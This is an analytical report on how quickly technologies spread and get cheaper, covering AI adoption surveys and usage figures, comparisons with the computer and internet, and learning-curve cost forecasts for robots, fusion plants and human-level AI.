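One way to check whether truncation explains the decline is to look only at technologies old enough for it not to matter. The average lag is about 117 years for the two inventions from before 1800 (ships and mechanised spinning), 53 years for those from 1835 to 1855, and 39 years for aviation and electric steel furnaces, from 1903 and 1907. For aviation and the furnaces, nine in ten lags were below about 65 years, although the data could have shown lags of more than 85. Truncation therefore can't explain much of this decline.

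Western countries provide another test because data exist for almost all of them, so few late adopters can be missing. Their adoption lags also fell, by about 0.8% for each year later that a technology was invented. Lags fell faster in the rest of the world, by 1.1%, but truncation is more of a problem there, so some of the apparent convergence between rich and poor countries may not be real.

The third test compares technologies over the same period, the first 20 years after invention. Based on interpolation between the published percentiles, about 15% to 31% of countries with usable estimates adopted the telegraph, telephone, electricity or car in that time. At least 45% of all 139 countries adopted personal computers within 20 years, and at least 51% adopted mobile phones. These last two shares could be higher, because many of the other countries lack long enough records. Adoption within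 20 years has become considerably more common, but the drop in average adoption lags from about 50 years to 14 exaggerates the change.

These figures all concern when a technology arrives. In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) measured how fast it spreads afterwards by fitting logistic curves to 112 technologies. According to their fitted trend, a technology first sold in 1743 took 44 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its maximum level, while one first sold in 2011 took 7.2 years. The trend remained when they controlled separately for the technologies' size, material use and lifetime, which is some evidence that the acceleration isn't just due to a change in the mix of products.

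Truncation may affect this result too. Greene and colleagues kept only the 1,750 of their 5,990 national records that fit well enough. A recent technology that spreads slowly has completed little of its adoption curve, so its records are probably less likely to have been kept than those of a fast one. Adoption speed also varied greatly among technologies of similar age, and no combination of technology and country characteristics that the researchers tried explained more than 32% of the variation. The year of invention is therefore a poor guide to how fast a particular technology will spread.

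## How fast AI is being adopted, from surveys and usage counts

People in most countries could try ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, so AI chatbots have had almost no adoption lag. It is much harder to tell how intensively people use them. At the end of 2025, survey estimates of adoption in the United States ranged from 18% to 78%, depending on what each survey counted.

### What the companies count

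ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to an OpenAI figure cited in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI was reporting more than 800 million by October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Google (2025) said in October 2025 that its Gemini app had over 650 million monthly users. The app had passed 1 billion by August 2026, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, repeated the figure in October.

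A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one. If 100 people use an app every week and another 120 open it once in a four-week month, the app has 220 monthly users but only about 130 in a typical week. Because OpenAI's figure is weekly and Gemini's is monthly, OpenAI's lead is larger than the difference between the two figures. 9to5Google understood the 2025 Gemini count to cover only the standalone app, which would leave out people who use the same models only in other Google products.

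OpenAI's count seems to have become broader. In late July 2026, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users, seven months after the company's target date. CTV News quotes an August announcement that OpenAI's "models now reach more than one billion active users", wording that doesn't specify ChatGPT or weekly use. ChatGPT had taken almost ten months to grow by about a quarter, so it is unlikely to have grown by another fifth, to 1.2 billion, in the two months to September. The 1.2 billion count probably includes people who use other OpenAI products.

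These figures don't show how much each person uses AI, since someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who works with a chatbot all day. Many people also use both companies' products, so adding the counts together would count those people twice. The share of ChatGPT users who pay stayed at roughly 4% to 6% between January 2024 and 2026, while the number of users grew eightfold. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites reports of 6 million paying users out of 110 million in January 2024 and 20 million out of 500 million in April 2025. In 2026, OpenAI reported over 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users.

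### Surveys of firms and workers

The US Census Bureau runs the largest business survey. It samples 1.2 million firms, of which about 20,000 answer in each two-week round (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Until late 2025, the survey asked whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a restaurant that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could reasonably answer no. In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to 17%.

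The share then stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December it was about 25%, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Comparing that figure with the 10% from autumn 2025 overstates the growth, because about half of the increase came from the new question.

Surveys of workers and executives give higher figures. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter. Respondents answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The pollster Gallup asks a random sample of employees, more than 23,000 in some rounds, how often they use AI in their role. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly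 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Survey | Who or what it counts | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, December 2026 | US firms, each counted equally | Any business function, past two weeks | about 25% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives, November 2025 | US firms, weighted by employees | The firm has adopted AI | 78% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
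| Real-Time Population Survey, May 2026 | US workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for the job | 45% |
| Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), August | US employees | A few times a year or more | 53% |
| Same | US employees | Daily | 16% |

Estimates of AI adoption vary partly because firms differ so much in size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56%. A hypothetical town might have 99 shops of five people each and one company of 1,000. If only ten people in the town use AI, all at the large company, then 1% of firms and less than 1% of workers use it, but 67% of workers have an employer that uses it.

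Allen considers such differences the most important reason the surveys disagree, but they can't be the whole explanation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, which raised the share from 18% to 32%. That closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the unweighted Census figure and the Atlanta Fed's 78%.

Wording probably explains much of the rest. The main European business survey shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks about each, which may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) used European data to predict how many American firms would report using AI for any purpose, and got 34% for early 2025. When the Census Bureau first asked about any purpose, in a single general question, half that share said yes. Executives may also know more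 about their firms than the people who fill in the Census form, 10% to 11% of whom say they don't know. Or executives may exaggerate, since many are under pressure to show that they are using AI.

The payments company Ramp measures AI adoption by checking which of its customers buy AI products, instead of surveying them. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts adoption at 46.6% and criticises the old Census question as confusing. The criticism was fair, but Epoch AI suspects that Ramp's customers adopt technology earlier than other firms, even after adjusting for industry.

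In two surveys, far more firms used AI than benefited measurably from it. In the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

### Comparison with the computer and the internet

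The best-known evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, in which Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compare it with the personal computer and the internet. They modelled their questions on ones the Census Bureau had asked about computers since 1984, then counted years from each technology's first mass-market product. Their starting points were the IBM PC of August 1981 for the personal computer, April 1995 for the internet, when the US government's network gave way to commercial traffic, and the release of ChatGPT for generative AI.

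The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that generative AI reached almost 40% of working-age adults in two years, while the internet took about five years to reach a similar level and the computer about twelve. The gap was much smaller at work, where 27% of workers used generative AI after two years and 25% used a computer after three.

The latest version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, raises the estimate of overall use in late 2024 to 45%. It also concludes that AI has spread faster at work than the computer did, whereas the earlier draft had called the two equally fast. Overall use had risen to 61.8% by the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026). The internet took about seven years to reach 60%.

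The starting dates are debatable, and Bick and colleagues say they chose them partly based on ChatGPT's answers. They note that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the computer's adoption look even slower. Counting AI from GPT-3's release in 2020 would add more than two years, so AI would have reached 62% in about six years, only a little ahead of the internet. But few members of the public used GPT-3, and a fair comparison would then also have to include the internet's years as a university network.

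Comparing the internet and AI once both were already common avoids having to choose a launch date. Internet adoption rose from 20% to 60% in about five years, and AI adoption rose from 44.6% to 61.8% in a year and three quarters. If both follow logistic curves with a ceiling of 100%, their growth parameters are 0.36 and 0.40, which means going from 10% to 90% takes about 12 years for the internet and 11 for AI. These speeds are indistinguishable, because the ceiling is a guess and the internet data include children and pensioners. Nearly all of AI's lead over the internet comes from its first two years.

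Existing phones and networks explain much of that head start. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine to use a computer at home, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. By 2022, about 97% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access, and ChatGPT was free. Adoption rates at home and at work support this explanation. Outside work, 34% of adults used AI after two years, while 5% used a computer at home three years after the IBM PC. At work, where employers generally paid for the computers, the gap between AI and PC use was small.

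ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than almost any other app. Epoch AI found two plausible exceptions, Pokémon Go and Threads, and people could join Threads with an existing Instagram account. Free access can't fully explain this speed, because most other free products on the same phones and networks grew more slowly.

Epoch AI also extended the trends in a popular chart of household ownership, similar to Our World in Data's. The trends implied that a product released in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10% of Americans and ten and a half to reach 30%. ChatGPT's weekly users reached 10% of Americans in just under two years and 30% about six months later. This comparison is rougher than Bick and colleagues' because it counts individuals for ChatGPT but households for the earlier products, and includes only earlier products that eventually reached 70% of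 homes.

### Trying AI and relying on it

Griliches found that farmers who tried hybrid corn planted it on only part of their land at first, and workers are adopting AI in a similar way. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Workers estimated that it saved 2.2% of hours. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

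AI assisted with 4.1% of work hours in 2024, when 28.2% of workers used it in a given week. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that AI helped with about 15% of a user's working time that year, and the same calculation gives 16% for 2026. So most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users. Bick and colleagues found that average weekly hours of AI use were flat among people who use it for work, although the FRED Blog says existing users are relying on it more heavily.

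Gallup's data give a somewhat different impression. In August 2025, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). A year later the figures were 53% and 16%, so daily use grew proportionally much faster than overall use. Both findings can be true if many people now use a chatbot every day but only for a few minutes.

Bick and colleagues also measured use task by task. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they performed and which they regularly used AI to help with. The highest rate, 61%, was for reading documents to gather technical information. For tasks such as driving trucks or collecting samples from patients, it was zero. The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow" because more than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only 2.8% of tasks had rates above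 50%.

Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Among employees whose organisations have introduced AI, 65% told Gallup that it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

People may use AI for more tasks as they gain experience. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI longer used it for more of their tasks, and that workers whose jobs included a task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for other tasks too. They suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, after which each further use takes little. But people who were keen from the start would also use AI longer and for more things, so the pattern doesn't prove that experience led them to use it more widely.

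Token counts grew much faster than hours. OpenAI's service for software developers processed 200 million tokens a minute in 2023, 6 billion in October 2025 and more than 15 billion in 2026. Some of that growth comes from reasoning models, which use more tokens for the same question, and some from AI agents that work on their own for long stretches. An agent that rewrites software overnight may add only a few minutes to its user's reported hours, so surveys of working time will increasingly underestimate how much work AI does.

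### Differences between countries

AI has reached poor countries quickly, but people there use it far less than people in rich countries do. Estimates based on web traffic suggest that in April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap is even wider as a share of the whole population, because fewer people in poor countries are online. The figures understate total AI use in the middle-income groups. In China, for example, which is an upper-middle-income country, OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT and people use Chinese chatbots instead.

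Differences in survey questions can reverse the ranking of rich countries. American workers are more likely than European workers to use AI on the job, but business surveys appeared to show European firms ahead. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of this contradiction to the American survey's narrow question. Both surveys measured the use of AI in producing goods or services, and by that measure about 7% of American firms used it in early 2025, compared with an average of about 4% in the European Union. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States.

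### Whether deep use will take decades

Epoch AI said in 2025 that AI had probably spread faster than almost any technology in history. It fitted an S-curve to Ramp's data and projected that about 80% of businesses would pay for AI by 2028. If this is right, workers who already use AI will also use it for more of their tasks.

By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations will take decades to change how they work to make use of AI, as factories did when they switched to electric motors. They expect this to take longest where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish this change from how quickly AI's abilities improve and how quickly companies build useful products from them. They discount the high adoption rates because those count people who barely use AI. If they are right, user numbers may keep climbing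 for the next few years while the share of work that depends on AI, and its effect on productivity, grows slowly.

Firms' forecasts are mostly modest. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that a net 4% of firms expect to start using AI over the same period. Such forecasts can be too low. In the first months of 2026, 20% to 23% of firms in the Census survey expected to be using AI within six months, and by December about a quarter were using it.

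The data on hours fit either reading. The share of work hours that AI assists rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about 21 months. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it would reach half of all hours in about 35 years. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it would take a little over eight years. But by mid-2029 the share would be only 10% on the first path and 13% on the second, a difference that a survey of 5,000 people could easily miss.

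## Cost forecasts for robots, fusion and human-level AI

Nobody sells a robot that can do most manual work, a fusion power plant, or an AI system that can do nearly any job, so forecasts of their cost have to use the cost curves of older technologies. Forecasts of AI adoption, by contrast, can start from surveys.

### How to forecast without a cost record

A careful forecast takes seven steps:

1. Choose older technologies that resemble the new one in size, complexity and customization, including some that failed or became more expensive.
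2. Estimate the cost of the first working unit, then raise the estimate. In the Pioneer Plants Study, estimates made during research covered only about half of the final cost on average.
3. Decide how much earlier production counts as experience.
4. Take a range of learning rates from the older technologies, with separate rates for new and mature parts.
5. Project production, and check that enough people would buy the product at each price along the way.
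6. Add a floor for materials, energy and anything else that learning won't make cheaper.
7. Repeat the calculation with many combinations of assumptions and report the range of results.

The choice of comparable technologies matters most, and there is no rule for making it. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* describes how the planners of STEP, a British fusion programme, combine records from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects to see how far each project went over its estimate. If eight in ten of these projects cost no more than 1.8 times their estimates, for example, multiplying a new estimate by 1.8 gives a budget with about an 80% chance of being enough. This works only if fusion projects go over budget about as badly as these other projects do, which nobody can check yet.

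### The cost of a robot

Suppose the first robot that can do most manual work costs $1 million, and households will buy it in large numbers at $20,000. Its cost has to fall 50-fold. Under Wright's law with exponent b, that takes 50^(1/b) robots:

| Learning rate | Robots needed to reach $20,000 | Cost of the 190,000th robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 150 billion | $158,000 |
| 20% | about 190,000 | $20,000 |
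| 30% | about 2,000 | $1,900 |

Someone also has to buy the early robots. At a learning rate of 20%, customers would spend about $5.6 billion on the first 190,000 robots, which a few large companies could afford. At 10%, customers would have to buy about 18 robots for every person alive, costing roughly 30 times the world's yearly economic output.

The calculation above assumes that every part of the robot gets cheaper at the same rate. But half the cost of the first robot, $500,000, might pay for mature parts such as motors, bearings and metal frames. Manufacturers have already made so many of these that robot orders add little to their experience. If the mature parts get 1% cheaper with each doubling of robot production and the new parts get 20% cheaper, the 190,000th robot still costs about $429,000. At those rates, the number of robots built would have to exceed the number of atoms in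 the observable universe before one cost $20,000.

That is an extreme case, because engineers would redesign a robot that contained $500,000 of ordinary parts. But even a modest fixed cost can make the target much harder to reach. The next table assumes that the mature parts never get cheaper and the rest of the robot has a learning rate of 20%:

| Fixed cost of mature parts | Robots needed to reach $20,000 |
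|---|---|
| None | 190,000 |
| $10,000 | 1.6 million |
| $15,000 | 13 million |
| $20,000 or more | the target is out of reach |

If companies made 1,000 robots in the first year and doubled output every year, they would reach 190,000 robots in under eight years and 13 million in under fourteen. A forecast that overlooked $15,000 in the cost of motors and metal would therefore be about six years too early.

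How cheap a robot needs to be depends on the buyer. A robot that works 20 hours a day for five years works 36,500 hours, so a $290,000 robot costs only about $8 an hour before repairs, electricity and interest. The cost would fall to $290,000 by the 46th robot at a learning rate of 20%, or by roughly the 3,300th at 10%. Factories that run day and night could therefore start buying robots long before households could afford them, and their orders would help bring the cost down.

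Humanoid robots already cost far less than $1 million. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, put the cost of making one at roughly $30,000 to $150,000 in May 2025. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, but it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. These machines can't do most manual work, so their cost is a doubtful starting point for estimating the cost of a robot that can.

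It is also unclear how much experience makers of humanoid robots have. Forethought estimated that companies had made fewer than 100,000 of them. The footnotes to another online version, *The industrial explosion*, show that almost all were social or companion robots, such as SoftBank's Pepper, and that only about 100 were robots of recent design, like Tesla's. At a learning rate of 20%, cumulative production must grow about 148-fold for the cost per robot to fall from $100,000 to $20,000. That means about 15 million robots if all 100,000 count as experience, but only about 15,000 if just the 100 recent ones do.

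### Robots that build robots

Forethought is mainly interested in what happens if robots can do all the work of making more robots. Halving the cost of a robot would then double the growth rate of the robot population, because the same amount of work would produce twice as many robots.

In their note, Davidson and Hadshar look at learning rates in other industries, measured as the number of times production must double before cost halves. Most of their industry figures come from Nagy and colleagues' data on 62 technologies, and range from 1 to 10 doublings for chemicals and from 2 to 10 for energy. The figure for the economy as a whole is 3. The only figure for robots, 1 doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double 1 to 5 times before its growth rate doubles.

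Small differences within that range have large effects. Suppose the number of robots first doubles in one year, and growth becomes twice as fast after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds six years. The table gives this limit for other values:

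| Doublings needed to halve cost | Learning rate | Upper limit on total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 years |
| 3 | 21% | 6 years |
| 5 | 13% | 10 years |
| 10 | 7% | 20 years |

Real growth would stop accelerating when robots ran short of energy, materials or space, but the table shows how much the speed depends on a learning rate that nobody has measured. The range of 1 to 5 doublings is also somewhat optimistic, because several of the industries in the note extend to 10 and the underlying data mostly cover products that survived and got cheaper. The figure for the whole economy comes from a study that measured research spending instead of units produced, so it applies only if robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

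Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. American manufacturing produces about half as much value each year as its buildings and equipment are worth, so it could in principle reproduce them in about two years. They think AI managers could cut that to a year or less. They also calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the usual pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. Building new factories at that speed would be very expensive, so they lengthen this estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace some of the paid human work. For comparison, the most recent doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years.

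Both methods assume that robots spend all their time making more robots and factories. In a reply to a comment on *The industrial explosion*, one of its authors acknowledged that people currently reinvest only about 20% of economic output and consume the rest. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long, and the six-year limit in the example would become 30 years.

Energy could also slow the first doublings. Another commenter pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as it took to make, so a factory that runs on today's panels could not copy itself and its power supply much faster than that. Others replied that better technology could shorten this time, since some plant species double their mass within days. The objection therefore applies mainly to the early years, when factories would still use existing equipment.

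One commenter expected superintelligent AI to need fewer doublings to halve a cost, because it would learn more from each experiment. The author replied that it might learn ten times as much from each robot, but that this would be a one-time gain that shifts the cost curve without making it steeper.

At a learning rate of 10%, producers would have to build 150 billion robots before the cost of one fell to $20,000. If they learned ten times as much from each robot, they would have to build 15 billion. A learning rate of 20% would reduce the number to 190,000 even without that gain.

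The author argued that a permanently steeper curve would be strange, because AI's advantage over people would have to keep growing, from perhaps ten times as much learning per unit to more than a thousand times. The commenter answered that this already happens when engineers get something right on the first try. Modern engineers can calculate whether a rope bridge will hold, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failed bridges before finding a design that worked. The author granted that the scientific method had made learning far more efficient, and that a similar improvement by AI could look like a permanently steeper curve.

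The random-search models support parts of both positions. In them, making ten times as many attempts per robot shifts the curve but leaves the long-run learning rate unchanged, as the author expected. The rate rises if engineers redesign the product so that each change affects fewer parts. So AI would make the curve steeper if it could simplify designs, but would bring only a one-time gain if it just tried more variations. The models can't show which kind of improvement would dominate.

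### Fusion power plants

Fusion plants would generate electricity by joining light atoms, usually two forms of hydrogen. Engineers have worked on three main approaches. One holds the hot fuel in place with magnets. Another compresses small fuel pellets, usually with lasers. The third combines magnetic fields with rapid compression. No commercial plant exists, so nobody has observed a learning rate.

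*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* applies learning to selected parts instead of the whole plant, mainly the magnets, the lasers or, for the combined approach, the equipment that delivers huge pulses of electricity. These parts are the most specific to fusion, and a factory could make many of them in identical modules. If magnets account for 30% of the first plant's cost and get 20% cheaper each time the total number built doubles, while everything else gets 2% cheaper, the tenth plant costs about 20% less than the first. With a 20% learning rate for the whole plant, the tenth would cost 52% less.

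To estimate the uncertainty, the method multiplies the expected cost of each part by three random factors:

cost = expected cost × materials × maturity × learning

The materials factor covers changes in the price of inputs such as superconductors. The maturity factor varies more widely for technologies at an early stage. The learning factor comes from fitting Wright's law to many random resamples of past data on a comparable product, which gives a range of learning rates. A computer then draws a random value for each factor thousands of times and records the resulting costs.

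If the factors are independent and have standard deviations of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, their combined standard deviation is 0.39. An expected cost of $10,000 per kilowatt then has a 95% range of about $4,600 to $22,000. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because resampling measures how much the past data scatter around their trend, but not whether a capacitor or a fission plant is a good guide to fusion.

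Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter?*, worked out the learning rates implied by earlier fusion cost studies. They collected 590 figures from 56 studies published between 1975 and 2024. For magnetic fusion, the average construction cost was $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,086 for a tenth, in 2018 dollars. Ten plants are 3.32 doublings, so the implied learning rate is:

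1 − (6,086 / 12,592)^(1/3.32) ≈ 20%

The researchers repeatedly drew random costs for a first and a tenth plant, paired them, and got an average of 19.5%. They report 30% for laser-type fusion and 20.7% for the combined approach.

The last two rates depend heavily on assumed starting costs. The studies gave no first-plant costs for these approaches, so Böhnlein and colleagues took the costs for magnetic fusion and added 30% and 50%, because the other approaches are less mature. A higher starting cost makes the fall to the tenth plant look steeper. Without those additions, the implied rates would be about 24% and 10%. The average first-plant cost for magnetic fusion is also raised by the inclusion of ITER, a huge international experiment that was never meant to be a cheap power plant.

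Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich made an independent estimate by surveying experts. According to IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, Tang found a large gap between the rates that earlier studies had assumed and a sensible range. Böhnlein and colleagues give that range as 8% to 20%, while press reports give 2% to 8%. The lower range fits Tang's description better, since the higher one would include the 19.5% implied by the studies of magnetic fusion.

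The table starts from $12,592 per kilowatt and shows what each rate would mean:

| Learning rate | Where the rate comes from | Cost of the tenth plant per kilowatt | Plants needed to reach $6,086 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5% | Implied by fusion cost studies | $6,100 | 10 |
| 15% | Top of the historical range for fission that Böhnlein and colleagues cite | $7,300 | 22 |
| 8% | Top of the lower range for fusion | $9,500 | about 420 |
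| 2% | Bottom of that range | $11,800 | about 70 billion |

At a learning rate of 8%, the world would need about as many fusion plants as it now has fission reactors before the cost fell to what the studies expect for the tenth plant. At 2%, learning would make almost no difference to the cost, so fusion would be affordable only if the first plants were close to affordable.

Forecasts of fusion costs are probably too low, because they start from estimates for designs that nobody has built, and such estimates are usually too low. For example, outside experts checked the early estimates for the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, an American fusion device, but its cost still rose so much that the government cancelled it. Later reviews found that planners had badly underestimated how hard the new components would be to make and how much rework they would need.

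Böhnlein and colleagues urge governments to rely on renewables instead of waiting for fusion. Low learning rates support that advice for fusion plants assembled on site, as fission reactors are. The case is weaker for designs built from many small identical modules, which might get cheaper faster. But learning would lower the cost of only the modules, and the plant would still need buildings, cooling and, in most designs, turbines.

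### The first human-level AI

Some researchers expect that the first AI system able to do nearly any job will be too expensive to change the economy for years. It might resemble OpenAI's o3 preview, which cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle to solve puzzles that people would do for about $5 each.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. They counted AGI as transformative only if it could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean about $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions that would all have to be met, estimated the chance of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied the results. The least likely condition, at 16%, was that the running cost would fall below $25 an hour.

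Their cost estimate started with the human brain:

1. The brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells, and each carries a signal about once a second. Ajeya Cotra, who had studied the same question, counted each signal as one calculation, which gives 10¹⁵ calculations a second.
2. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought nerve cells were about 1,000 times more complex than this assumes, and that they compute about 100 times a second whether or not they send a signal. That raises the total to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹.
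3. A leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, could do about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second and might cost $2.50 an hour to rent at large scale.
4. Matching the brain would therefore take at least 100,000 chips and cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

They used a round figure of $1 million an hour, which would have to fall about 40,000-fold, to about $25. They expected better chips to cut the cost by at most a factor of 100, so most of the reduction would have to come from AI that needed far less computation than the brain.

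The estimate of the brain's computation accounts for almost the entire gap. With Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵, a single H100 would be enough, and human-level AI would have cost $2.50 an hour in 2023. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways to measure the brain's computation and gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. The evidence was therefore consistent with AI costing anywhere from far less than a worker to tens of thousands of times more.

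Costs since 2023 suggest that many kinds of work need much less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. Toby Ord, for example, estimates that AI agents at their most economical cost $0.40 to $40 an hour on software tasks. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol when the model launched in 2026. At that price, a model that writes 100 tokens a second costs about $11 an hour, plus the cost of the text it reads.

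These figures don't settle the argument, because no system can yet do nearly every job. The remaining abilities might need far more computation, and if so, the first system to have them all could still be very expensive. How long it stayed that way would depend mainly on whether software keeps improving. The table shows how long a cost of $1 million an hour would take to fall to $25:

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Years needed |
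|---|---|---|
| 1.27-fold | Better chips alone, at the rate Allyn-Feuer and Sanders measured | 44 |
| 5-fold | Near the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates | 6.6 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye's average | 4.1 |

The faster rates come from benchmarks and may not apply to human-level AI. Still, a working but expensive system would remain unaffordable for decades only if prices fell much more slowly than they have since 2023.

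An expensive AI system could also matter before it became cheap enough for ordinary jobs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that cost is almost irrelevant for a task that needs doing only once, such as designing a weapon. A high hourly cost would probably also be acceptable in AI research. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing, an idea that cuts the bill by 10% saves $100 million a year. The company could spend 10,000 hours of AI work on that idea at $10,000 an hour, or $100 million in total, and break even within a year. Such ideas would also lower the cost of running the AI.

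People often reply to this argument that software costs almost nothing to copy. Forethought expects developers to be able to run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as they have trained it, whereas manufacturers would need years to make millions of robots. Copying also spreads out the cost of training. A system that costs $10 billion to train and then works for a billion hours across all its copies has a training cost of $10 an hour.

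But every copy needs chips and electricity to run. A data centre with a million chips could run 125,000 copies of a system that needs eight chips each, but only ten copies of one that needs 100,000. The reply is therefore strong if human-level AI needs about as much computation as current models, but weak if it needs as much as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the brain does. They put the chance of the world building enough chip factories and power plants by 2043 at only 46%, assuming all the earlier conditions were met.

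Scarce chips could keep the price of human-level AI high even if its running cost were low. If a system could do work worth $100 an hour on chips that cost $10 an hour to own and operate, companies would compete for those chips, and the rent could rise towards $100 an hour. Until new factories increased the supply, chip owners would collect most of the savings, and employers would have little reason to replace their workers.
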